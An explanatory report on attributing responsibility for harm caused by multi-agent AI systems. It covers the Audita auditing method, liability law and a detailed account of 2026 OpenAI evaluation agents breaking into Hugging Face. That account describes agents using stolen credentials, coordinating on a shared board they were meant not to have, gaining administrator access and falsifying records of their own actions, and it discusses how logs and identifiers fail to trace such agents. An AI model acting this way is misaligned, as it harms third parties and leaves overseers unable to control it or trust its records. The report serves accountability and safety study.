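The two catalogue agents now each bear some responsibility for the loss. If ten agents had made the same mistake, each would score 1/10, because the loss would have been further from depending on any one of them.

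The degrees are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. In the original purchase they add up to 5. When two reports are wrong, the order, the approval and the payment still score 1 each, since stopping any of them would have prevented the loss. The payment agent, which did exactly as it was told, therefore scores twice as high as either agent that got the price wrong. That is defensible as a measure of causation, but the finance director could not use it to decide how much to bill each party.

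### Silence and faithful copying

An omission raises a different difficulty. Suppose the checking agent crashed and never answered, and the purchasing system treats ten minutes of silence as approval. The log then contains no action by the checking agent that could be called a cause. If its silence counts as an event, it passes the but-for test, because a rejection would have stopped the order. But the warehouse manager and the seller's sales clerk were also silent, and an objection from either would have stopped the order too, so the checking agent's silence stands out only because the agent was supposed to answer.

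An agent can also pass on someone else's error. If the seller's web page had listed the bolts at "24 euros each", the catalogue agent would have copied the price accurately and still scored 1. It would have failed at its job only if the company expected it to confirm the unit of sale as well as copy the price.

In both cases the causal facts are clear, but it is still unclear who had which duty. A duty here is an obligation assigned to an agent or a party beforehand, and a breach is a violation of that duty. The payment agent's duty was to pay approved orders within the limit. It did so, and its score of 1 does not mean that it breached a duty.

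### From a signed message to a verdict

Audita is a system that combines causes with duties. Du and Chen, who work at Duke University, designed it mainly for fleets of robots under the control of AI, where a machine's maker, a software supplier and a factory owner might all blame one another for an injury. It works equally well for a purchase:

1. Each agent signs its messages, and a tamper-evident log stores them. A message must also cite the earlier messages it acts on and state the effect it is meant to have. The order for 400 units would cite the buyer's request and the price message.
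2. Someone declares which outcome to investigate, for instance "the company holds at least 10,000 bolts more than it needs". The software follows the citations back from there.
3. A gate removes every command whose effect never arrived. It would remove the duplicate order because the seller rejected it. The accepted order then scores 1 instead of 1/2, which fits common sense better.
4. The software looks for minimal causes among the remaining messages and grades them. It includes an agent's silence only if that agent had a duty to act.
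5. It runs the system again without each suspected cause. If the risk of the outcome doesn't fall by a set margin, it drops the accusation.
6. The verdict for each agent states its duties, any breach, its degree of causation and the harm. These are the four elements of negligence in law.

The citations are the agents' own statements about what they relied on. A language model may cite a message that did not influence it, and the rerun in step 5 should expose that. But it may also omit one that did, and a search that follows citations could then miss the real cause.

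Here is a possible verdict on the original purchase, with invented duties:

| Agent | Duty | Breach | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue agent | State the unit of sale given in the catalogue | Yes | 1 |
| Planning agent | Order the requested quantity in the unit quoted | No | 1 |
| Checking agent | Reject orders whose quantity differs from the stock list | No | 1 |
| Payment agent | Pay approved orders within the limit | No | 1 |

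Only the catalogue agent both breached a duty and was a cause of the loss, so Audita would describe only that agent as culpable and the others as involved. It can also note that an agent merely passed something on, or report a breach that made no difference. For example, if the second planning agent had a duty not to repeat orders, it breached that duty with its duplicate order, but the duplicate was rejected and did not cause the loss.

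The checking agent bears little blame here because the table gives it no duty to look up pack sizes. If it had a duty to approve only orders that state a pack size, the same actions would put it in breach as well. Du and Chen varied only the duties in their test cases, keeping the causal facts fixed, and the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of the cases.

### How well it works

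Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of agents that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers answered independently, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Some of the faults were planted. The measure was responsibility error, the distance between the degrees a method reports and the true ones, so 0 is perfect:

| Method | Responsibility error |
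|---|---|
| Language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Replay that changes one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Shapley values come from game theory and average the difference that each participant makes over all possible combinations of the others.

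The true degrees in this test took duties into account, which put any method without a list of duties at a disadvantage. The judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, could name only one culprit, although both a solver and the aggregator were responsible in 138 of the 145 failures. It is also an open model well behind those in use in late 2026. So the test is weak evidence of how a current model would do if given the duties and allowed to name several culprits. The most informative comparison is between Audita with and without the list of duties. Without the list, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time, so its advantage over that method came from the list and not from its subtler definition of a cause.

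The next test used simulated robot accidents, with patterns taken from 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors. Du and Chen also used the definition to work out the right answers, so this mostly confirms that the software calculates what the definition requires. The language model acting as judge named a culprit in all 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another set, a worker was struck during maintenance because a supervisor had failed to send a stop command. Judges blamed an innocent participant in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless the prompt listed the supervisor as a candidate.

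Forged entries did not affect Audita's verdicts because they failed the signature check. On a copy of the log without signatures, the same forgeries framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts. Audita reports a range for each degree, and deleting entries widened that range, but it still included the true value.

Insiders with valid keys are harder to stop. Suppose a malicious planning agent follows a hidden rule: if a price message arrives, order a hundred times too much and cite that message; otherwise, order correctly. The catalogue agent could report "24 euros per box of 100" and still become a cause of the loss, with a degree of 1. Du and Chen carried out similar attacks in 600 incidents, and the victim's degree rose to 1 every time. But Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had broken no duty, and Audita always produced evidence against the attacker. This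 is a good practical reason to keep causation and culpability apart.

### What the log cannot prove

These guarantees require that the company can rerun its agents exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the log, and that nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the log, 15.7 per cent of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita still blamed nobody wrongly. When a company uses a hosted model that it cannot rerun exactly, the replay gives only statistical evidence.

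Calculation time also limits Audita, because it roughly doubles with each additional possible cause. Eight possible causes took 0.92 seconds and 14 took 62 seconds. At that rate, 20 would take over an hour. All the evidence comes from simulations and a small mathematics team, and nobody has yet shown Audita working on physical robots or in a company's live system.

Without replay and signatures, Audita loses most of its advantage. On the 184 Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for three ways of prompting the same language model as a judge. It identified the right step in 32.1 per cent of cases, compared with 25.5 to 33.7 per cent for the judges. A company that wants more accurate verdicts than such a judge can give therefore has to set up replay and signatures before anything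 goes wrong.

Even a perfect log can't always settle who is responsible, because agents can make honest mistakes. Suppose the seller's page shows "24 euros" beside a photograph of a single bolt. The catalogue agent reports "24 euros each", which is a sensible reading and breaks no duty, but it is wrong and the company loses money. Du and Chen prove that, as long as honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on an agent's own messages and what it received can both clear every agent that kept to its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. In this case, meeting both requirements would mean clearing the catalogue agent and also finding it at fault. To catch the mistake, the auditor would need to know how many bolts 24 euros buys, and finding that out was the catalogue agent's whole task.

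So a log can prove that an agent complied with its duties, but not that everyone whose mistake caused harm has been found. Du and Chen therefore offer their verdicts as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not as a division of legal liability.

### Foreseeability as a filter

Audita excuses an agent that broke no duty. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose to excuse a party that could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. They start from a list that links each party to the models, tools and agents it developed, deployed or maintains, so their result names people and organisations directly. For a party p:

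contribution(p) = probability of the harm in the actual run − probability of the harm without p's decisions

responsibility(p) ∝ contribution(p) × foreseeable(p)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The term foreseeable(p) is 1 if a reasonably informed party in p's position should have anticipated the harm, and 0 otherwise. Because the standard is what p should have anticipated, a supplier cannot avoid responsibility by neglecting its own testing.

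In the original purchase, this gives sensible results. For simplicity, we assume that the agents would behave the same way every time. The catalogue agent's supplier has a contribution of 1 − 0 = 1. A firm that sells price look-ups should foresee that a missing pack size will lead to wrong orders, so its product is 1. The payment agent's supplier also has a contribution of 1, but it had no reason to foresee a misread catalogue, so its product is 0.

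The formula fails in the variant with two catalogue agents if different suppliers run them. If one supplier's decisions were removed, the other's report would still have led to the loss, so each supplier's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying by foreseeability leaves both scores at zero. If one supplier ran both agents, removing its decisions would remove both reports, and its contribution would be 1. Under the formula, two careless suppliers therefore escape responsibility for mistakes that a single supplier would have to answer for.

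Hu and colleagues' rule against evasion requires any party with a positive contribution to a foreseeable harm to bear some responsibility. It doesn't help here, because neither supplier's contribution is positive. They also require all parties' shares and a "residual institutional responsibility" to add up to 1. The residual falls on institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification or compensation but failed to. If nobody else has a positive score, these institutions bear the whole loss. In the bolt case the company would probably get a share too, since it ran the agents that ordered and approved. Either way, the two suppliers that made the mistake bear none of the loss. Measuring contribution by the Halpern–Pearl degree would fix this, because each supplier would then start from 1/2.

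Foreseeability is also hard to judge because it depends on how one describes the harm. The developer of a language model can foresee that the model will sometimes leave out a detail, but hardly that it will leave out the pack size of these bolts. In this formula, foreseeability must be either yes or no, and the developer's responsibility depends entirely on which.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the contribution directly, so investigators have to estimate it from logs and replays. In their example, an agent on a website makes a poorly targeted search and then leaves the site for an outside search engine. They attribute the first error to the developer of one of the agent's skills, who should have specified where to search, and the second to the platform's operator, who should have restricted navigation. Both judgements are reasonable, but they depend on obligations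 that the log does not contain. Hu and colleagues also recommend that each party document its obligations before deployment, which would give investigators the missing information.

### Many hands

Linking an agent to a responsible party is simple when the agent has one owner, but few agents do. For example, one firm trained the catalogue agent's model, another wrote the agent's instructions, and a third built the tool that fetches web pages. An engineer at the company connected the agents, and a manager decided that one automatic check was enough.

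Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). It was one of four barriers to accountability that she described:

- Many hands: groups build and run computer systems, so there is often no single person who both caused a harm and was at fault.
- Bugs: people treat software errors as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking.
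- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights to their software but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does.

The other three barriers can all appear in the bolt dispute. The supplier might say that language models sometimes drop details, or point to a licence that excludes all losses, while the buyer says that the AI did it. The finance director can reject these excuses. Many hands is harder to overcome because it can arise when everyone is honest and each person did only a small thing. Precise causal analysis may make it worse by showing that a dozen people each have a degree of 1. One of Nissenbaum's remedies was an explicit standard of care for people who produce software, so that others could tell who had fallen short.

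Thirty years later, many companies have not settled the matter even internally. In October 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's business school published a survey of how companies use AI, Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). More than 1,000 business leaders took part, and Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives their answers on who is responsible for a consequential error by an AI system:

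| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The employee using it | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10 per cent |
| Unsure | About 10 per cent |

The survey measures opinion, so it cannot show which answer is right. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between companies. But *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Hà Tĩnh, says that when Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, put the question to senior executives, they most often replied that they had never thought about it. The report adds that 48 per cent of the managers let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect. In those companies, the approver is an obvious candidate for the responsible party, provided that they check the work before approving it.

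Entrepreneur also describes an American electronics company where a marketing employee used AI to set and publish prices. A mistake in the prompt discounted one of the company's main devices by 85 per cent for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. The faulty step, the employee's prompt, is easy to find. Whether the employee alone should be held responsible depends on whether someone else was supposed to approve large discounts.

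### Teams in which nobody checks

Leaving duties unassigned also makes errors more likely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. These goals were incompatible, so the experiment showed which one the agents would sacrifice.

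Each team had a project manager and eight coders, each with its own part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

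That analysis only shows a correlation, and it relies on another Claude model to classify the transcripts. The experiments with different ways of organising the team are stronger evidence:

| Change to the team | Gain in safety score, in points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A document setting out the safety requirements | 15 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 |
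| Safety lead and document together | 32 |

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The safety lead received a similar instruction, but it was the only agent to receive it and also had the authority to change any file. A duty seems to have little effect when everyone shares it.

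The results were less clear when the agents built a news recommender. The gap was between 3 and 17 points, with the smallest for Mythos Preview, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Claude models. Still, the sepsis result fits the bolt purchase well. The checking agent compared "400 units" with "400 needed" and left the meaning of "unit" to the catalogue agent. A company that followed this advice would make the checking agent responsible for the number of bolts that arrive, and would let it open the catalogue page to check that number.

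Naming a safety lead reduces errors and gives an investigator a clear breach to look for, but a person or an organisation still has to be accountable for what the lead does.

### Writing the duties down first

People can assign blame without a written list of duties, as courts do when they ask what a reasonable person would have done. Audita can also apply a standard of reasonable conduct, but someone has to define it beforehand in terms that a program can test. Without a definition, the company and its supplier could agree on every entry in the log and still argue about whether a careful catalogue agent would have mentioned the box. If the company writes the rule only after the loss, the supplier can fairly object that nobody had told it about the rule.

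The parties should also agree on the duties together, because whoever writes the list decides much of the verdict. The company could otherwise give the supplier's agent a duty to prevent every wrong order and its own checking agent no duties at all. For the bolts, a fair list might look like this:

| Duty | Agent | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| State the unit of sale and its contents with every price | Catalogue agent | Its supplier, under the contract |
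| State the total number of bolts in every order | Planning agent | The engineer who configured it |
| Compare that number with the stock needed, and reject the order if they differ | Checking agent | The purchasing manager |
| Pay only approved orders within the limit | Payment agent | The head of accounts |

Suppose the original error happens again under this list. The price message omits the contents, so the supplier must answer for it. If the planning agent then orders "400 units" without stating the number of bolts, the engineer must also answer for that. If the checking agent crashes and the system treats its silence as approval, the silence is now a breach, and the purchasing manager must answer for it. If two catalogue agents from different suppliers make the same mistake, each supplier is in breach with a degree of 1/2, and neither can use the other's mistake as an excuse.

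The list also needs an entry for losses that occur even though every agent kept to its duties. The photograph of the single bolt would lead to such a loss, and no log would contain a breach that caused it. The company and the supplier could agree in advance to split these losses, or the company could insure against them.

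## A real case: working out whose agents broke into Hugging Face

A list of duties helps only if the investigator knows whose agents were involved. The bolt company knows this from the start because it bought or configured every agent in the purchase. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was evaluating them. Hugging Face soon had a detailed account of what the agents had done but, unlike the bolt company, did not know who was running them.

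The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay of the incident, from its earlier public notice, and from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents are inside parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
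| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without naming a culprit |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to one of its own evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learns that it has already revoked two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

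Sources differ on the date of OpenAI's enquiry. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI, puts it on 16 July, the day of the disclosure. OpenAI's later written report, which is probably more reliable, puts it on "the next day".

### What the agents did

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, and its staff had used language models to help reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used an open model on Hugging Face's own computers instead.

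The replay contains 17,613 actions. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face reconstructed them from its own logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside computer they had used as a base. The number is a poor measure of the damage because most of the actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were taking.

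### Why the log did not name OpenAI

A service's log usually identifies the account and computer behind a request, but these agents used other people's. They had found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, and the outside computer belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Anyone who traced the log entries would have reached the owners of the credentials and Modal's customer, none of whom had sent the agents. In the terms of the PROV standard, the record described many activities but had no reliable "acted on behalf of" link.

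Names in the record could also mislead. The software on the outside computer was called CyberGym, which is also the name of a public security test. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties' roles. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an unknown third party had set up the software and chosen its name.

Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on either. Its disclosure said it might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. Both possibilities suggest that someone had deliberately used a model to attack Hugging Face, and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A wrong guess could have had serious consequences. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from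 a Chinese company, which he thought would have caused an international crisis.

### How two revoked credentials identified the party

OpenAI had its own evidence, but at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced this to a cybersecurity evaluation, and it seemed to be an internal problem.

The next day they examined files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two because its own investigators had found that an intruder had taken them. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

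The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two unrelated intruders can steal the same ones. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely. So Hugging Face's records contained a clue to who was responsible, though it is unclear when anyone there noticed the server name or recognised it as OpenAI's. The two companies had to talk to each other to link the actions Hugging Face had recorded to OpenAI's agents.

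OpenAI could have made progress earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the same kind of evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. Better logging would not have helped, because staff had already seen the evidence.

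### Which of OpenAI's agents took part

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. But the evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, and naming the models did not show which agents had been involved.

On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a fuller answer in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

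The names on the message board were not enough to identify the agents, because the agents had chosen the names themselves and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents responded by inventing a signature scheme, and at least 19 published keys, but no outside authority had confirmed whose keys they were.

Wijk and colleagues therefore took 100 messages at random and searched transcripts of the agents' runs for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, they found either the agent or an agent whose script had probably posted the message, and they could not trace the last one. This is good evidence that investigators can trace messages to individual agents, even among hundreds of agents using invented names.

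The tracing worked only because the final set of transcripts was nearly complete. OpenAI had first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 included transcripts from every agent that a simple search could connect to the message board, and covered a little over 90 per cent of that activity. An investigator who receives only the records that look suspicious can easily misjudge who did what.

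The count of 700 is less certain than the tracing result. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers caught several errors and could not rule out that the model had misled them. They took no payment from OpenAI but depended on it for the data, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

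The agents had also assigned work to one another. In a sample of 30, nine had received assignments that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. This resembles a delegation chain, but no principal had authorised the coordinator to assign work. Knowing which agents gave the orders helps OpenAI understand and repair its models, but OpenAI has to answer to Hugging Face either way, because it ran all 700 agents.

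### Records that an agent can alter

Some agents falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found such changes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All were small and obvious tests, though the researchers could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its automated graders and monitors. Both findings can be correct if those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers received.

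A log that an agent can write to is only as trustworthy as the agent. Tamper-evident logging would reveal later changes to an entry, but not that the entry was false from the start. Software that the agent cannot reach should therefore write the log, and investigators should compare it with someone else's records. The link of 20 July was convincing partly because it rested on records from two companies.

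### What outsiders found later

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way into the servers, but found no sign that they had got in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its August report does describe an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers say the activity went further.

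Two outside experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. One based this on the agents' behaviour, which matched that of OpenAI's known agents "to a tee". Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than the match of 20 July, because other agents could behave the same way, especially once the details are public.

Outside researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to activity affecting a dormant German wiki and RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of the incidents only after others had made them public. In the case of an Australian government portal, 12 weeks passed between the access on 18 June and the notification on 10 September.

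### What an identifier could have changed

On 10 July the agents found 14 working credentials that let whoever held them change data on Hugging Face. An agent using such a credential passes a check that only tests whether the credential is valid, and the log then records the credential's owner instead of the agent.

Sharing credentials causes a similar problem inside a company. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for an internal service, so an entry under that credential could show that one of the agents had acted, but not which one. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new research work in early July.

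Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and a week later the companies worked out that the agents were OpenAI's. If Hugging Face's logs had contained an identifier that outsiders could trace to a responsible organisation, it might have been able to call OpenAI on the first day. The call would have come too late to prevent the intrusion, but it might have limited what followed, because in that week agents went on to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

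However, these agents might well have carried no identifier. OpenAI did not intend them to reach Hugging Face, so it had little reason to give them one for outside services. Even an agent that has an identifier can leave it out when using a stolen user credential, and pass as that user. Hugging Face could refuse every agent that does not identify itself, but it would first have to tell agents from people. If the network attached the identifier, outside the agent's control, it would be harder to drop, but this would fail if the agent found a route that bypassed that network.

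The case is also unusually favourable to investigators. OpenAI had kept extensive records, contacted Hugging Face itself, and admitted responsibility within a day of making the connection. Someone who had sent the agents on purpose probably would not have asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials. Without that request, Hugging Face's evidence would have been limited to 17,613 actions and the name of a server, which an intruder might have planted to incriminate someone else.

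## What the law asks for before and after the act

Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in because OpenAI had kept records and came forward. The law can require companies to keep records even when they would rather not, and it can decide who pays when no one comes forward. Some current rules cover permission before an AI system acts, others cover the records it produces while running, and others cover liability after something goes wrong.

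### Permission for the product

The most detailed rules on permission are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Before selling such a system, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must show that it meets requirements that include risk management, logging and human oversight. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

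The assessment approves a product rather than its individual actions. Even if the Act covered the company's purchasing agents, they could pass the assessment in spring and order 40,000 bolts in autumn without these rules requiring a credential check on the order. Kolhe (2026), in *The Attribution Gap*, argues that complying with the Act still depends on identifying agents, because nobody can manage the risks of an agent they cannot identify. Identifying agents is sensible, but the provisions Kolhe quotes do not mention an agent's identity, and Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software.

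### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. A system is high-risk if it is either a certain kind of regulated product, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives examples including recruitment, credit checks, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that buys bolts is not high-risk on either ground.

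Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider describes, in advertising as well as manuals. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material suggests otherwise. On this reading, a company that used a general office agent only to buy bolts might still have to keep logs because of how the agent's maker advertised it.

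Under the draft, regulators should also assess linked agents as a whole when their actions together serve a high-risk purpose, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. If one agent reads job applications, another ranks them and a third sends the rejections, the provider cannot avoid the rules by arguing that each agent does little or that a person makes the final decision. The guidelines are not binding, and in November Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft.

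None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logs. How many agents do so will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant design change.

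### What the logs have to contain

Three articles deal with logs:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

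Article 12 requires the logs to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations where the system may be substantially modified or may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. aai-institute's guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

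Suppose that these duties applied to the bolt purchase and the company kept this log:

| Time | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Catalogue agent | Price look-up completed |
| 10:03 | Planning agent | Order created: 400 units |
| 10:04 | Checking agent | Order approved |
| 10:05 | Payment agent | 9,600 euros paid |

The company could argue that this log is enough, because it shows which agent acted and when, and a surplus of bolts does not endanger anybody's health, safety or fundamental rights. But the log contains neither "24 euros each" nor "box of 100", so the company could not use it to identify step 2 as the faulty one. A log with full messages and links between them would show where the pack size disappeared. The Act allows both logs, so the company would need its own reasons to choose the better one.

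The log fields required for biometric systems are more useful. They include the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An equivalent rule for purchasing would require the log to include the catalogue entry behind each order, so an investigator could quickly find "box of 100".

Two other features limit what the logs can prove. Each company keeps only the logs under its own control, so the supplier may hold the catalogue agent's messages while the company holds the order and the payment. Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, so the two could produce conflicting versions of the price message. The 2026 amendment requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of models, tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with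 the Act. That agreement could give the provider access to a supplier's records, but it is meant to support compliance, not to settle losses.

### Product liability and missing evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies after harm has occurred. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, so courts have not yet decided any cases under it.

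The company could not use the directive to recover its 9,504 euros. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under it, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. A purely financial loss is not enough. The directive would apply if the example were slightly different. Suppose the catalogue agent leaves out the strength of the bolts instead of the pack size. The company builds a playground swing with bolts that are too weak, one breaks, and a child is hurt. The family sues the supplier of the catalogue agent.

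The family has to prove that the agent was defective, that the child suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them. So if the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order has to be proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.

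Article 10 then allows the court to presume some of what the family cannot prove:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
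| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the product is technically complex, and the family shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. The safety-rule presumption also strengthens the AI Act's logging duty because, according to the directive's preamble, the presumption covers products that lack a legally required logging function.

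These rules change what it pays to record. Suppose that ten people sue a supplier for 100,000 euros each, that its agent was at fault in three of the accidents, and that complete logs would show which three. Suppose also that without logs, only one of the ten could prove a claim unaided, while under the new rules courts would presume a defect and a causal link in eight cases, including the three real ones. The supplier would pay:

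| | Complete logs, disclosed | No logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants have to prove everything | 300,000 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Courts may presume what is missing | 300,000 euros | 800,000 euros |

The logs would cost the supplier 200,000 euros if courts applied no presumptions, but they save it 500,000 euros when courts do, because the supplier can clear itself in the seven cases where its agent was not at fault. If courts applied the presumptions in only two of the ten cases, keeping no logs would still be cheaper.

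A supplier that never kept logs is also less exposed to the presumption about withheld evidence, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence it has. The family would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases and show that a defect was likely. The company's own copy of the messages may make this possible, but showing a likely defect is harder than showing that the supplier refused to disclose evidence.

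The time limits for suing are a reason to keep logs longer than the AI Act requires. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the claim usually expires ten years after the product reached the market. A supplier that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act and still lack the evidence to rebut a presumption in year four.

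A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have introduced similar rules on disclosure and presumptions for fault-based claims involving AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so companies have only national law and their contracts to rely on for losses like the one over the bolts.

### California and Colorado

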